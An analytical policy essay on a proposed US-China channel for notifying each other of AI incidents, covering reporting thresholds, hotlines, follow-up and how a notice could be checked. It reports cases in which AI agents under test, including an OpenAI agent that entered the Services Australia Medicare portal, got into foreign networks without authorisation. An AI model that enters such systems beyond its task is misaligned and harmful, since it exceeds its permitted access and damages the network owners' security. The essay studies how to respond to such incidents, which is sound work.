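American officials proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, shortly before the September summit. The resulting White House fact sheet covers it in one sentence. According to The Korea Times, which quotes the fact sheet, the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI is Trump's abbreviation for "super intelligence".

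*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account, which says the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", compare views of its benefits and risks, and work together to stop its misuse. That sentence refers to dialogue in general and does not mention notices of incidents. In May, the Chinese foreign ministry had announced in similarly general terms that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

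Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that each government would get a direct way to warn the other of serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Reuters, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

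According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent described the channel as a way for a government to report a serious incident involving its own models. Such a channel is more useful to a country that knows its agent has strayed than to one that finds an unknown agent in its network and wants to ask whose it is. The Vienna Document gives its members the right to ask about unusual military activity and requires a reply within 48 hours. Neither government has publicly said that the victim of an AI incident would have the same right.

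### Thresholds, staffing and follow-up

Neither government has said publicly which incidents are serious enough to report. Berkowitz (2026) noted this in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the question was still unresolved. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

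The Australian case shows that it would be difficult to base the reporting threshold on harm. Officials at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, rated the impact as low. Nine days later, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable", mainly because the agent had acted without being asked. If the rule covered only damage, the US, where OpenAI is based, would have had nothing to report. But if governments had to report every unauthorised visit to a foreign website, they could overlook serious notices among the trivial ones. If one run in 100 million made such a visit, two billion runs would produce 20 notices.

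A workable threshold might cover any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a network run by the other country's government or armed forces, whatever the damage. That would include the Medicare portal but exclude the German wiki and Hugging Face. Because many companies and researchers depend on Hugging Face, the two governments might want to add a short list of important private networks.

Staffing matters because a notice has to reach people who can understand it. OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips, which also receives hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. They read the email after about 35 hours and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Australia's signals intelligence agency heard that evening, and the country's AI Safety Institute and cyber security coordinator heard on 19 September. This notice went from an American company to the government of a close American ally.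 A notice to Beijing would probably have to pass from the company to Washington, then to a Chinese ministry and finally to whoever runs the network, with officials at each stage deciding what to leave out.

Brookings recommends regular contact between technical experts in key government agencies, with no bargaining over concessions. Experts who already know each other's systems could assess an incident notice faster than diplomats. They would also more easily recognise a hoax, such as a false confession sent by somebody who wanted a crisis.

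Follow-up is the least developed part. LaRoche argues that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to an incident. They would need to agree on whether the recipient may question the developer, how soon it must get an answer, and whether either side may publish the notice. The victim might want secrecy as well as the sender. The security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the intrusion without the agency's consent. A government that had found a rival's agent in a naval network would have even more reason to keep the intrusion secret.

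### Hotlines and unanswered calls

Tianjiao Jiang, the Fudan University scholar who proposed red lines for attacks on nuclear command, also wants a hotline between the US and Chinese militaries. An incident notice needs accurate technical detail, which may take days to collect, whereas a hotline is useful in the first hour. An American commander could tell a Chinese one that an attack was unintended and that engineers were trying to stop it, even if nobody could yet explain the cause.

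Brookings separates measures that make an AI-driven military crisis less likely from measures that limit the harm from one. A hotline mostly limits harm, and it can do so only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Two years earlier, Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, had said that on the few occasions when Washington used an existing hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

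Beijing turned down the 2023 call for political reasons, so better equipment would not fix this. It seems to treat such calls, like other military contacts, as something the United States has to earn. A written notice is a little less vulnerable to political refusal, since the recipient can read it without appearing to grant anything. But the recipient's staff have to open it, and the Australian email went unread for a day and a half even though there was no political quarrel.

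Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more optimistic. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and is useful to both. Their model is the 1998 agreement on maritime consultations. They want the two governments to set up the new channel before a crisis, so that officials will already have used it for small matters when one comes. The maritime agreement did not prevent the fatal collision near Hainan in 2001, so it is better evidence that the two countries can keep meeting than that meetings prevent dangerous behaviour.

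Tsinghua CISS thinks the wider dialogue should begin with misuse by non-state actors, including AI-enabled cyber incidents. That would be an easy start because neither government would have to admit fault. It would also postpone discussion of the 2026 intrusions, since those came from malfunctions at large developers, not from criminals.

### A confidence-building measure and its limits

Erica Lonergan considers the channel a confidence-building measure, which may reduce the risk of unwanted escalation, and argues that people should not judge it as arms control. It would not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. On this view, the channel could succeed even if both countries kept building more capable systems, as long as each was less likely to mistake the other's accidents for attacks.

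Lonergan is hopeful partly because both governments worry about AI's influence on decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a 2021 paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. However, she notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Party. Officials who think this way might be reluctant to report an incident that made the Party look as if it had lost control.

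The channel gives governments few new opportunities to lie. A government that ordered an intrusion and got caught could use the channel to report a malfunction, but it could issue the same denial at a press conference. A written notice might even constrain it slightly, because the notice would contain specific claims that the victim could compare with its own records.

Silence is a bigger problem, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a government that finds a foreign agent in its network initially estimates a 20% chance that it got there by accident, and that countries report 60% of accidents before the victim finds out but only 5% of deliberate intrusions, because they usually keep spying secret. If the government was notified before it found the agent, its estimate rises to 75%. If it wasn't, the estimate falls to about 10%.

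These figures assume that honest parties report quickly, which OpenAI did not do in Australia. If countries reported only 10% of accidents in time, not receiving a notice would lower the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 20% to just 19%, and receiving one would raise it to just 33%. Governments could therefore make the channel more useful by getting their own companies to report faster, without any agreement with the other side.

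In September OpenAI promised to publish incident reports within six business days if they are ready, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Incidents that affect a third party go on what the company calls its Slow Track, according to Tom's Hardware, with a first notice "as soon as possible". These are the incidents a foreign government would most want to hear about. Publishing a flaw before the victim has repaired it would help other attackers, which is a reason to delay publication but not a private warning.

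### One notification, checked line by line

Suppose an agent under test at an American company enters a Chinese naval supply network at 2:10 on a Saturday morning and leaves at 5:40. The company finds out on Monday and tells Washington, which sends Beijing a notice on Tuesday. The navy's engineers can check much of it themselves:

| What the notice should contain | How the recipient could check it | What would remain uncertain |
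|---|---|---|
| The times of entry and exit, and the addresses the agent used | Compare them with the network's logs | Whether other agents got in where nobody keeps logs |
| The files it read, changed or left behind | Look for the files and their traces | Whether it copied anything else |
| The flaw or password it used | Try it on a copy of the system | How long the sender had known about it |
| The model and version | Rerun the recorded session in a facility both sides trust | Whether a second model took part |
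| The task, and the agent's own record of its work | Compare the record with a hash sent at the time | Whether anyone expected or wanted the intrusion |
| When and how the company stopped it | Watch whether the activity ended then | Whether copies are running elsewhere |

The first three lines are realistic, because OpenAI's email to Australia described the flaw, what the agent had read and the test file it had made, and offered supporting evidence. Services Australia's testers confirmed the flaw, and its security team checked the logs for anything the agent had done that the email left out. Neither check required trusting OpenAI's account of its motives.

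The lines on the model and its task are needed to tell an accident from an order, and no government has agreed to provide them. As with the sealed log of human approvals, the company would have to send Beijing a daily hash of its test records long before anything went wrong. Even a genuine record could mislead. If it showed that an agent was given a puzzle and searched a Chinese server for the answer, the intrusion was probably an accident, but the record would look much the same if an intelligence agency had set the puzzle knowing the answer was there.

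An honest notice would also harm American interests. It would reveal the flaw to the Chinese navy, which could then repair it, and American spies might have been using the same flaw. Beijing would also learn from the agent's record what an unreleased American model can do. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, but in this case Beijing would need the sensitive details to check the notice. The harm also makes a full notice more believable, since a government that had ordered the intrusion would be reluctant to reveal the flaw it had used.

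Finally, suppose the notice lists 40 actions and the navy's logs show 43. The extra three may come from a clock error, a second agent the company missed, or an operation Washington is hiding. If the Chinese engineers ask about them, they might get a harmless explanation within a day. But by asking, they would also reveal to Washington that their logs had recorded those three actions, which would help anyone planning another intrusion. The engineers might therefore say nothing and keep watching, and Washington would never learn that its notice had made them more suspicious.
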